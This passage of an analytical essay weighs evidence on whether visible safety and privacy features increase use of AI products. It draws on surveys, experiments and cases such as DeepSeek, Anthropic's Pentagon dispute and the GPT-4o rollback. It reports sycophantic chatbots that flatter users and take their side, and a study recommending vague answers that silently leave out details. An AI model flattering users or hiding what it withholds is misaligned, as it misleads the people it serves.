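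The privacy part of the argument also relies on thin evidence. White and van Basshuysen cite the survey of 208 Americans by Li, King and colleagues to show that users may fear being identified by neighbors more than by the state, but that survey described the weaknesses of decentralized apps and left out data breaches. A central system can also be misused without a malicious government, as when police in Singapore obtained contact data under an ordinary criminal law that the minister said he had not considered. White and van Basshuysen do say that centralized apps need strict laws against other uses of the data, but Singapore passed one only afterward. They also point out that police could use a decentralized app by searching a suspect's phone for a code recorded at the scene of a burglary.

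Later evaluations disagree. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps* sides with White and van Basshuysen, concluding from a model that the decentralized approach made tracing slower. But it also identifies uptake as the critical factor and warns that false alerts can lower uptake by undermining users' confidence, especially if an app sends warnings based on symptoms alone. Researchers who studied Norway's first app used data from that centralized system to estimate that it could technically detect about 80% of contacts. AlgorithmWatch reports that they expected the Exposure Notification system to do as well or better.

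The objection is stronger on evaluation, because privacy rules left most governments unable to measure what their apps achieved. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Contact tracing applications* (2022) proposed letting users volunteer anonymised data for research. An otherwise decentralized app could offer this option and still run on Apple and Google's system if the companies allowed it. The volunteers would probably be less worried about privacy than other users, as they were in the German study that tracked people's phones, so their data would not represent all users.

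## Surveys and experiments on safety features in AI products

European policymakers predicted in April 2020 that more people would use tracing apps they could trust, and they have made roughly the same prediction about AI. One purpose of the EU's AI Act, under Article 1, is to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence". The article lists this aim alongside protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, but does not claim that protection causes uptake. Other sources come closer to that claim. Better Internet for Kids, an EU website, credits the law and related policies with both guaranteeing safety and strengthening uptake. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on labels for AI systems, calls trust a key prerequisite for uptake.

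Visible protections can increase AI use through trust only if they make people trust AI more and that trust makes people use it more. Surveys can show how closely trust and use are correlated, but experiments are needed to show whether a protection changes either.

### Using AI without trusting it

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, conducted between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*), but 66% said they intentionally used it regularly (Melbourne Business School, *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*).

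The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, reports that 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI. Even if all of them used AI regularly, another 20% of respondents must have used it regularly without being willing to trust it, which is at least three in ten regular users. Many people also rely on AI more than their answers about trust suggest, since 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy.

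In the same survey, 70% thought that AI needed regulation. This is good evidence that people want rules, but weaker evidence that rules would attract new users, because people can want rules for a product they already use.

A more recent survey of American AI users found even less trust. In June 2026, *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. Only 35% to 37% of each major assistant's users said they trusted AI in general. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so they don't show that trust fell.

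Trust in a company does not match its share of users either. Among Zou's respondents who ranked both, 59% ranked Anthropic's Claude as more trustworthy than OpenAI's ChatGPT. But ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Claude for 7%.

Zou's data suggest that people may come to trust an AI assistant by using it. Among Claude's users, 76% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41% of people who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou notes that the survey doesn't show whether using an assistant creates trust or trust leads people to use it. The same problem affected surveys about the German tracing app, whose users trusted it far more than non-users did.

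### What AI users say they would pay for privacy

Some safety features in AI products, such as a certificate or a guarantee that no employee will read the chats, reassure users without restricting them. Others, such as refusals, limit what users can do. Privacy protection in tracing apps was mostly of the first kind, because storing contacts on phones restricted the health authorities and left users with nearly the same app.

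Zou tested three guarantees whose only drawback for the user was the price. In each of six questions, respondents chose one of two imaginary AI plans or neither. The plans varied in monthly price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its models on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Dividing the score for each guarantee by the score for one dollar of price gives the guarantee's value in dollars.

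| Feature | Worth per month | Effect on the chance of choosing the plan | Share of choices for which it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | +11.6 points | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | +6.7 points | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | +3.1 points | 16% |
| Price | | −1 point per extra dollar | 38% |

Price was the most common main reason, but the two privacy guarantees, on human review and on training, together accounted for 45% of choices. Respondents cared much more about preventing human review of their conversations than about keeping the conversations out of training data, although public debate has centred on training. The guarantee against human review was worth $9.45 for tasks that respondents didn't consider sensitive and $15.24 for highly sensitive ones.

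Everyone in Zou's experiment already used AI, and Zou left out the cases in which respondents chose neither plan. The experiment therefore shows that privacy could help one AI company win customers from another, but not that it would persuade anyone to start using AI.

The plans were also hypothetical. More than 80% of respondents said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Some of the others may never have seen such a plan at a price they liked. Still, people overstated their willingness to install tracing apps, and they probably overstate what they would pay for privacy too.

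About 60% of Zou's respondents didn't know whether their assistant trained on their conversations. Those who did know used an average of 0.34 more of the five protective tools listed, such as temporary chats and deleting their history. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale went with using 0.17 more tools. Zou concludes that people fail to protect themselves because they lack information, not because they don't care.

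The figures don't fully support this. Moving from the lowest level of concern to the highest would add about 0.67 tools, twice as much as knowing the policy. People who want to protect their data also have more reason to look up the policy, so their knowledge may partly result from their concern. But if most users don't know how their assistant treats their data, a company's privacy policy can't have attracted them.

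### A privacy risk with real money

Respondents to another survey, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), rated their concern about AI misusing personal information at about 73 on a 100-point scale. Most said they would not share personal data to get more personalised answers. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used small sums of real money to test a similar exchange on 610 people.

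Participants could choose a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI use their data to pick one worth 35 (50 coins equalled one dollar). Using the AI carried a risk of losing 30 coins later. For one group, the loss would come from a random surcharge. For the other two, it would come from a leak of their data to a seller's pricing algorithm, which would then charge them more. The leaked data would be preferences, such as attitudes to risk, in one of these groups and gender, age and income in the other. The money at stake was the same for all three groups, so any difference between them came from the idea of a leak.

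When the researchers told participants that the chance of a loss was 30%, about half of each of the three groups used the AI. Using it paid 35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins on average, compared with 20 for the standard basket. When participants knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, 56% of the surcharge group used the AI, compared with 42% of those whose preferences might leak and 34% of those whose gender, age and income might leak.

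A vague privacy threat put people off, but a precise one did not. Similarly, general promises in privacy messages for tracing apps tended to do more harm than specific descriptions of protections. The size of the effect is uncertain because, with about 100 people in each group, the gap between 34% and roughly 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. A real company would also struggle to tell customers the exact chance of a leak.

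Erlei and colleagues then offered participants a privacy label that would remove the risk in a second round. Participants named the most they would pay, the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the label is worth to them. The average bid was close to 15 coins, the most that someone who cared only about money should pay, and the researchers interpreted this as strong demand for independent certification.

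There are two reasons to doubt this reading. Bids could range from 0 to 30 coins, so people who didn't know what to bid and chose the middle would also have bid 15. The surcharge group also bid about as much to escape a lottery that had nothing to do with privacy, which suggests that participants were paying to avoid a loss, whatever its cause. Privacy did affect bids once the harm had happened. People who learned that their data had leaked raised their bids by about three coins or more, while people who had drawn the surcharge barely changed theirs.

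In the second round, 80% of the people who had bought the label used the AI, compared with 43% of the others. This is the strongest sign in these experiments that a privacy guarantee can increase use, but part of the gap comes from who bought the label. People who had used the AI in the first round bid more for the label (17.7 coins on average, compared with 13.6), so they were more likely to get it. Unlike most real labels, this one was also a perfect guarantee that everyone had reason to believe.

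### Certificates and labels

A seal of approval is the simplest visible safety feature, but its effect on trust is unclear. *Bridging the Communication Gap* cites one study in which AI labels raised trust and another in which they didn't. In an earlier experiment, *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), labeling car AI "trustworthy" had no significant effect on whether people thought it would abuse its advantage over them.

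Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) measured both trust and an investment decision in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and deciding how much of it, if any, to let an adviser at an online bank invest. Each participant was offered one of four advisers: an AI with no stated checks, an AI certified by TÜV (a German inspection agency known for testing cars), an AI with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly, or a certified human adviser.

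| Adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average sum invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI, no stated checks | 3.16 | €51,673 |
| AI with certificate | 3.06 | €54,454 |
| AI with mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,020 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust or the sum invested. The sums rose with the strength of the check, but the AI with a proof could have attracted anywhere from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more than the one with no checks. The study was too small to rule out a useful effect on investment, though trust did not move in the expected direction.

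The wording may have weakened the labels' effect. Participants read that the certificate did not ensure that the AI worked correctly, and that the proof did not ensure that the AI followed proper standards and processes. A bank's marketing department would probably make these caveats less prominent.

People who trusted their adviser more invested more, and differences in trust accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the amounts invested. This fits the idea that trust leads to use. The link between the label and trust was weaker. Participants who saw the proof did feel they understood the adviser better, averaging 3.30 on a five-point scale compared with 2.95 for the AI with no checks. The extra privacy assurances in Ireland's tracing app similarly made people feel better informed without improving their understanding.

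After giving their answers, participants learned that the adviser had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year. This changed their trust substantially, leaving a considerable difference between the two groups. An imaginary investment is a poor guide to what people do with real savings, but in this experiment the adviser's results affected trust more than certificates did.

### Notices and warnings

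Some safety features only inform users. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), participants discussed a policy with a chatbot that tried to persuade them. Some of them saw a notice that it was an AI, along with the EU's label for AI-generated content. Of those who saw the notice, 97.8% remembered it, but it made no detectable difference to how warmly they felt about the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. It didn't protect them from persuasion either, since support for the policy rose by 13.1 points on a 100-point scale with the notice and 12.6 without it.

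A plain notice therefore seems to have no effect on goodwill toward a company. Warnings about a specific fault reduce it slightly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take the user's side. The banner above the chat had four versions: no text, a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the same warning with a statement that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

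The plain notice had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings lowered trust and made people slightly less likely to say they would use the chatbot again, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. A drop of 0.15 puts the average person who saw the warning at about the 44th percentile of willingness to return among those who saw no banner. Participants had real conversations with the chatbot, but the study measured return use by what they said they intended to do.

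The warnings made the chatbot slightly less appealing, but people were no less likely to believe they were in the right and no more willing to repair the conflict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest changing how the chatbot behaves instead, for example by having it ask questions before it takes a side. Users might like that less than a warning banner, because they tend to prefer chatbots that agree with them.

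### Refusals

Refusals are the safety feature that AI chatbot users are most likely to encounter, and the one that most clearly restricts them. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people send requests to chatbots while playing a part, such as a humorist collecting old jokes for a book or someone who wanted to use the same jokes against a minority. The researchers varied whether the chatbot answered in full or held back in one of four ways. After each reply, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to keep using the chatbot.

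| Reply | Willingness to keep using the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 |
| General information with the useful details left out | 4.3 |
| Refusal with reasons | 3.3 |
| Refusal with an offer of something related | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.5 |

A flat refusal lowered ratings of the chatbot by about three points on a scale that spans six. This effect is far larger than those of labels and warnings, but the participants were only pretending to need an answer, and they rated the chatbot seconds after it refused. Most of the requests also looked harmless, so a refusal would have seemed unreasonable to anyone who didn't know the motive.

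Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answer as the best way to combine safety with a good experience. It gives general information without mentioning that it has left anything out. It was the least visible of the four safety measures and also the least unpopular, which does not fit well with the idea that visible safety attracts users. Vague answers also raise a question of honesty, because a user who needs the details for a good reason may not realise that the chatbot could have given them.

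The ratings come only from people who received a refusal. None of these experiments included parents choosing a chatbot for a child or employers choosing one for their staff, who might prefer a product that refuses more.

Votes on real answers show a similar pattern. Stefan Pasch (2025) analysed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI models' answers. According to Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, answers that refused on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, compared with 36% for other answers. However, Pasch did not adjust for the kinds of requests that led to refusals, and people who vote against an answer may not stop using the product.

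Kireyev came closer to measuring such a decision by recording whether users in two public collections of real chats sent another message after the first reply. AI models generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers an almost identical one. Because chance largely determined which users got a refusal, comparing the two groups comes close to an experiment.

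Kireyev's estimates were precise enough for 13 samples, each pairing one model with one set of conversations. A refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points in seven samples and had no clear effect in the other six. A simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect, because people who make risky requests tend to send fewer messages whatever the reply. Users of Koala-13b, an early open model, were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal, but the difference was only about 3 points after Kireyev accounted for what they had asked.

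The loss was largest, at 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023. It fell to 13.4 points for the November 2023 version and 9.8 for the January 2024 version. Later refusals may have been less irritating, or users may have grown used to them. In the November version, the loss was 16.6 points for short refusals and 9.6 for long ones, so wording seems to matter, as Zheng and colleagues found.

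In one sample of GPT-3.5 users who made many risky requests, people appeared more likely to write again after a refusal, though the increase could be due to chance. Of those who typed another message, 78% repeated the request or pushed harder for an answer, so another message is an imperfect sign of satisfaction. The records also come mostly from enthusiasts and testers on research websites, and someone who abandons a conversation after a refusal may start another later.

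## What AI users and companies did when safety or privacy differed

Outside experiments, AI products that differ in safety usually differ in price, quality and publicity too, as tracing apps did. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the difference in safety or privacy was public enough or large enough that it could have affected how many people used a product. The usage figures are mostly estimates by market research firms, which track samples of phones and web traffic and sometimes disagree.

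### DeepSeek: a free chatbot with servers in China

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free chatbot app. It had more than a million downloads within about two weeks, according to Appfigures' *DeepSeek Crossed a Million Downloads and is About to Challenge ChatGPT*, while Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok, had not yet reached 500,000. DeepSeek ranked second worldwide among AI products that month in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, by the venture capital firm a16z, although the app was available for only part of the month.

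DeepSeek stored its users' data in China, and critics warned that the Chinese government could access it at any time. Users could have known where their data was stored because the company said that it used "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China", according to Fortune's *China's DeepSeek is no longer on South Korea's app stores* (2025).

Reviews of the app suggest that some people used it anyway to save money. According to Appfigures' *This Week in Apps*, 14% of the positive reviews mentioned switching from ChatGPT for that reason. ChatGPT's paid plans cost $20 or $200 a month at the time. Censorship and privacy came up in 37% of the negative reviews. Reviewers had presumably tried the app, so the reviews leave out people who avoided it because of the servers.

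Usage peaked on 28 January and then fell quickly. The Korean figures below are from Bloomingbit, a news site, and the worldwide figures are from TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*.

| Date in 2025 | Daily users of the app in South Korea | Daily visits to the website worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 191,556 | 49.0 million |
| 29 January | 132,781 | 40.8 million |
| 30 January | 96,751 | 34.1 million |
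| 31 January | | 29.2 million |

Bloomingbit attributed the Korean drop to security fears and the spread of government and company bans. But worldwide visits fell by 30% over the same two days in which Korean use halved. TechRadar attributed the worldwide decline to fading curiosity, which probably explains part of the Korean drop too. The rest could be due to worry about data, or to the Korean figure counting app users while the worldwide figure counts website visits, which may fall at a different speed.

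Regulators acted after use of DeepSeek had peaked. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante (2025), ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data on 30 January. DeepSeek had told the Garante that European law did not apply because the company did not operate in Italy. In South Korea, the app became unavailable in Apple's and Google's stores on 15 February, more than two weeks after daily use had halved, while the company worked with the authorities on privacy. People who already had the app could keep using it. About 1.2 million South Koreans had used it in the fourth week of January, more than any other chatbot except ChatGPT, according to PBS News.

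ChatGPT's weekly mobile users in South Korea rose during the same weeks, from about 1.5 million around New Year to just over 2 million in the week of 3 February. The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* attributes this growth to distrust of DeepSeek. Distrust may explain some of it, but ChatGPT passed 2 million before DeepSeek left the app stores, and excitement over DeepSeek may have led more people to try chatbots in general.

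DeepSeek shrank more slowly in the United States, from 179,000 daily users in September 2025 to 114,000 in March 2026. The March figure was about 1% of the daily users of the seven leading chatbot apps, according to *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly series by the app analytics firm Apptopia. This decline, too, can be explained without privacy concerns. Apptopia also found that about half of occasional AI app users quit in any given month, so an app that gains millions of curious users from the news will lose most of them unless they find a reason to stay.

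DeepSeek's first weeks show that a well-publicised privacy problem does not prevent a surge in use when the product is free and good. They are much weaker evidence on whether the problem shortened the surge.

### Claude, ChatGPT and the Pentagon

On Friday 27 February 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lost its contract with the US Defense Department because it refused to loosen its safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later OpenAI announced its own contract, after the department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). By Saturday Claude was the most popular iPhone app in the United States, and by Monday it led on all phones, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

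The dispute did not change the chatbots that ordinary people used. Someone who moved from ChatGPT to Claude that weekend was responding to a company's public stand, and Claude gave them no more protection than it had on Thursday.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower that Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on Friday and by another 51% on Saturday. Sensor Tower also estimates that about four times as many Americans deleted ChatGPT on Saturday as on Friday, and that its one-star reviews rose by 775%.

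Lee doesn't give the number of people who deleted ChatGPT, so a fourfold rise could still be small. ChatGPT's US daily users fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but they were only 2% below the level of the previous week. Most of the fall was therefore either the usual weekend dip or very brief. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's US downloads fell by 5% on Sunday 1 March, whereas Similarweb, a rival firm, estimated that they rose by 3.67%, according to Digiday. Both firms recorded a steep rise for Claude.

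Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times Claude's. At that ratio, if 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's mobile audience would have grown by 60%.

Claude's downloads had also started rising before the dispute. On 8 February, Anthropic ran a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked ChatGPT for putting ads into its answers and promised that Claude wouldn't. Ariel (2026) estimates in *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* that Claude's downloads rose from about 62,000 a day in January to 225,000 on 17 February, ten days before Anthropic lost its contract. In the week of the game, ChatGPT's downloads fell by 2%, and those of Gemini, Grok and Perplexity by 12% to 18%.

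The promise of no ads concerned the product itself, unlike the stand against the Pentagon. Respondents in Zou's survey valued answers without sponsored content at $6.46 a month, so some viewers may well have cared about the promise. But a Super Bowl advertisement reaches a very large audience and would raise downloads of a little-known app almost regardless of what it promised.

The table shows Apptopia's estimates of each app's share of the Americans who use a chatbot app on a given day.

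| Month | Claude | ChatGPT | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | | 57% | |
| January 2026 | 1.5% | 45.3% | |
| February 2026 | Nearly 4% | 42% | Super Bowl advertisement on the 8th, lost contract on the 27th |
| March 2026 | 10% | 38.7% | First full month after the dispute |
| April 2026 | 13.1% | 38.1% | |
| July 2026 | 16.6% | | |
| August 2026 | 14.4% | | |

The last two figures seem to include Meta AI, unlike the earlier ones, so Claude's share would have been higher if they had excluded it.

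ChatGPT's decline began well before the dispute. Its US share fell by 15 points between August and February, while the share of Google's Gemini, which benefits from Google's control of Android and Search, doubled to 25%. Gemini's web traffic grew by 28% in December 2025 and ChatGPT's fell by nearly 6%, according to Fortune (2026). ChatGPT was still the world's most downloaded app in March and April, according to Appfigures' *AI Took Three of the Top Ten App Download Spots in April* (2026).

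Publicity from the dispute very probably caused the spike in Claude's downloads, and the product probably explains much of what came after. In early March, Apptopia attributed Claude's rise mostly to product improvements and promotional campaigns, and doubted that consumers were rallying behind a company under government pressure. It pointed out that Claude had been climbing since late January and that the share of users who left had fallen from 55% in August to 36% in February. But Apptopia wrote this before it had the figures for March, when Claude's daily users grew by 167%. Product improvements also don't easily explain why downloads doubled on exactly the two days of the dispute.

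Downloads fell 57%, from 7.4 million in March to 3.2 million in August, according to Apptopia's September brief. Daily users kept rising until June, and in August they were only 12.4% below that peak. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it six months later, up from 25%. The newest users in that figure must have joined by about March, since it takes six months to measure. Many of the people who joined around the time of the dispute may therefore have stayed, but nobody asked them for their reasons.

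The share of Claude's mobile users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May. That share should have fallen if people had abandoned ChatGPT on principle, and Apptopia concluded that Claude was not taking ChatGPT's mobile users. Most people seem to have added a second chatbot. Some had practical reasons to do so, since Claude did best on technical tasks in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of why people choose each assistant, and an unusually large share of Claude's users were developers.

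Some of those who did leave ChatGPT probably left over politics, and may not have been thinking about safeguards. President Trump had attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company", and Axios found people on social media citing a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president to a pro-Trump campaign group.

The public account also oversimplified the dispute. Lee describes Anthropic as refusing to partner with the department. But Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the company was proud of its work for the military, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, and wanted to continue with only two exceptions. OpenAI's contract contained similar limits. Consumers who thought they were choosing a company that stayed out of military work were mistaken, much as many users of Singapore's tracing app were mistaken about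 what it recorded.

### GPT-4o: users who wanted the flattering model back

In the dispute with the Pentagon, the more cautious company gained users. In August 2025, OpenAI met resistance when it withdrew a model that critics considered too flattering.

GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT for a long time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to it because of sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them, according to the timeline in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026). Even without that update, GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 on 7 August.

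Users noticed the change at once, but they described it as a loss of warmth. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes called the replacement a "bait-and-switch", and that its writer said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring the model back. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* (2026) says OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, though Platformer dates Altman's promise to the Sunday after the launch.

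Some of the anger over GPT-4o's removal had causes other than flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of the online campaign to keep GPT-4o, found that the anger came mainly from users who had built the model into their work or formed an emotional bond with it. The researchers concluded that losing the choice turned complaints into protest. Someone who depends on a tool may object to its sudden removal even if the replacement is better. OpenAI (2026) similarly said that some paying users needed more time to move their creative work to the new model.

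OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). There are three problems with taking this figure as evidence that hardly anyone wanted the flattering model.

First, OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying customers, so most users couldn't choose it. If one user in twenty pays, 0.1% of all users is 2% of those who had the choice. The one in twenty is an assumption, but the correction is large for any plausible value. Second, users got a newer model unless they selected GPT-4o, and people often keep a default even when they would prefer something else. Third, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is still many people. Fortune put its monthly users at an estimated 810 million in late 2025, and 0.1% of that is 810,000, though the number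 on any one day would be lower.

The effect on total use is impossible to isolate. ChatGPT's US daily users fell in the four months up to February 2026, but the decline began about three months after the GPT-5 launch, while Gemini was growing fast. OpenAI also restored GPT-4o so quickly that unhappy users had little time to decide whether to leave. GPT-4o's final retirement was a better test, but it coincided with Anthropic's advertising campaign. Claude's downloads were still climbing four days later, and some of its new users may have been among GPT-4o's last users.

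OpenAI's experience fits the experiments on refusals and warning labels, in which people were less keen to use a chatbot that was less accommodating or came with a warning about its flattery. It also shows, as those experiments couldn't, that a minority attached to a less cautious product can win concessions even when the large majority accepts the replacement without complaint.

### Chinese models inside American products

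Companies that build products with AI also choose between models, and their customers usually can't see which model a product uses. Some of the cheapest capable models are Chinese and have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them on their own computers.

Airbnb uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, in its customer service. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company relied on Qwen because it was "fast and cheap". Two congressional committees questioned him about this in a letter (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They objected that such models manipulate and suppress information, and that using one could endanger customers' data and the integrity of Airbnb's systems.

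Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, said its Composer 2 model performed on a par with leading American systems at a lower cost. It disclosed only later that it had built the model on Kimi, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). Programmers who adopted Composer 2 before then could not have taken its Chinese origin into account. Airbnb guests who ask for a refund are in much the same position.

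The chiefs of the crypto company Coinbase and the AI startup Lindy have publicly recommended Chinese models to cut costs, according to Slashdot. Axios reported that a model from the Chinese company MiniMax was the most used in February 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fifth, and 12 models ranked above OpenAI's. These figures leave out developers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and developers who compare prices on a marketplace are probably more sensitive to cost than most.

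The committees' chairmen, both Republicans, acknowledged in a July letter to the delivery company DoorDash that American firms may use Chinese models for their competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customization, according to the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026). They are still investigating what this use means for national security and cybersecurity.

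Companies appear to have put cost and quality ahead of the risk. But the chairmen investigated companies that used Chinese models, so a company that rejected them over security would have had no reason to appear in the inquiry. Without knowing how many companies rejected them for that reason, nobody can say how much security affects these decisions.

It is also unclear whether companies using Chinese open-weight models are choosing less privacy. The DeepSeek app sends its users' conversations to servers in China, but a company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers in the United States need not send customers' data to China or to any AI company. This can be more confidential than using an American model that runs only on its maker's servers. The remaining dangers, such as built-in censorship or hidden flaws, are harder for the company to detect and nearly impossible for its customers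 to see.

This difference may help explain why Chinese models spread among American businesses while the DeepSeek app fell to about 1% of American chatbot-app users. Cost probably matters more, though. A business that handles millions of requests saves money on each one by using a cheaper model, while most individuals use free versions of ChatGPT or Gemini and would save nothing by switching.

### Buyers, app stores and regulators

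In these cases, much of the pressure over safety came from institutions that control access to products or buy them in bulk. The South Korean authorities and the two app stores stopped new downloads of DeepSeek for everyone in the country, including people who would have accepted its privacy terms. Apple and Google had similar power over tracing apps. Such restrictions protect users whether or not they understand or want them, but this one didn't reach Koreans who had already installed the app.

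A big buyer can also push against safeguards. The Defense Department punished Anthropic for keeping two of its safeguards by cancelling a contract and designating the company a supply chain risk, which affects other companies that sell to the department. Anthropic received the letter making the designation on 4 March. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the designation applied only where a customer used Claude directly in work for the department, so the vast majority of customers were unaffected.

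On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to reject Anthropic's challenge to being labeled a supply chain risk (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling lets the Defense Department continue removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform national security tasks. Over the summer, a federal judge in California had reached the opposite result under a different rule, finding that the department had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

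Anthropic lost a government customer over its safeguards, but the resulting publicity probably won it many consumers. It is unclear whether the company gained overall, because Claude's consumer app is only part of its business and the designation could have deterred companies that hope for defense contracts, even where it didn't apply to them.

American companies face no such gatekeeper when they use Chinese models, because the law doesn't prohibit it. The House committees have sent letters and asked questions. According to Slashdot, a committee aide said they were also examining whether the United States has a good enough strategy for its own open-weight models, so that companies don't have to choose between expensive or restricted American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. Cheaper American models could change what companies choose without making them care more about security.
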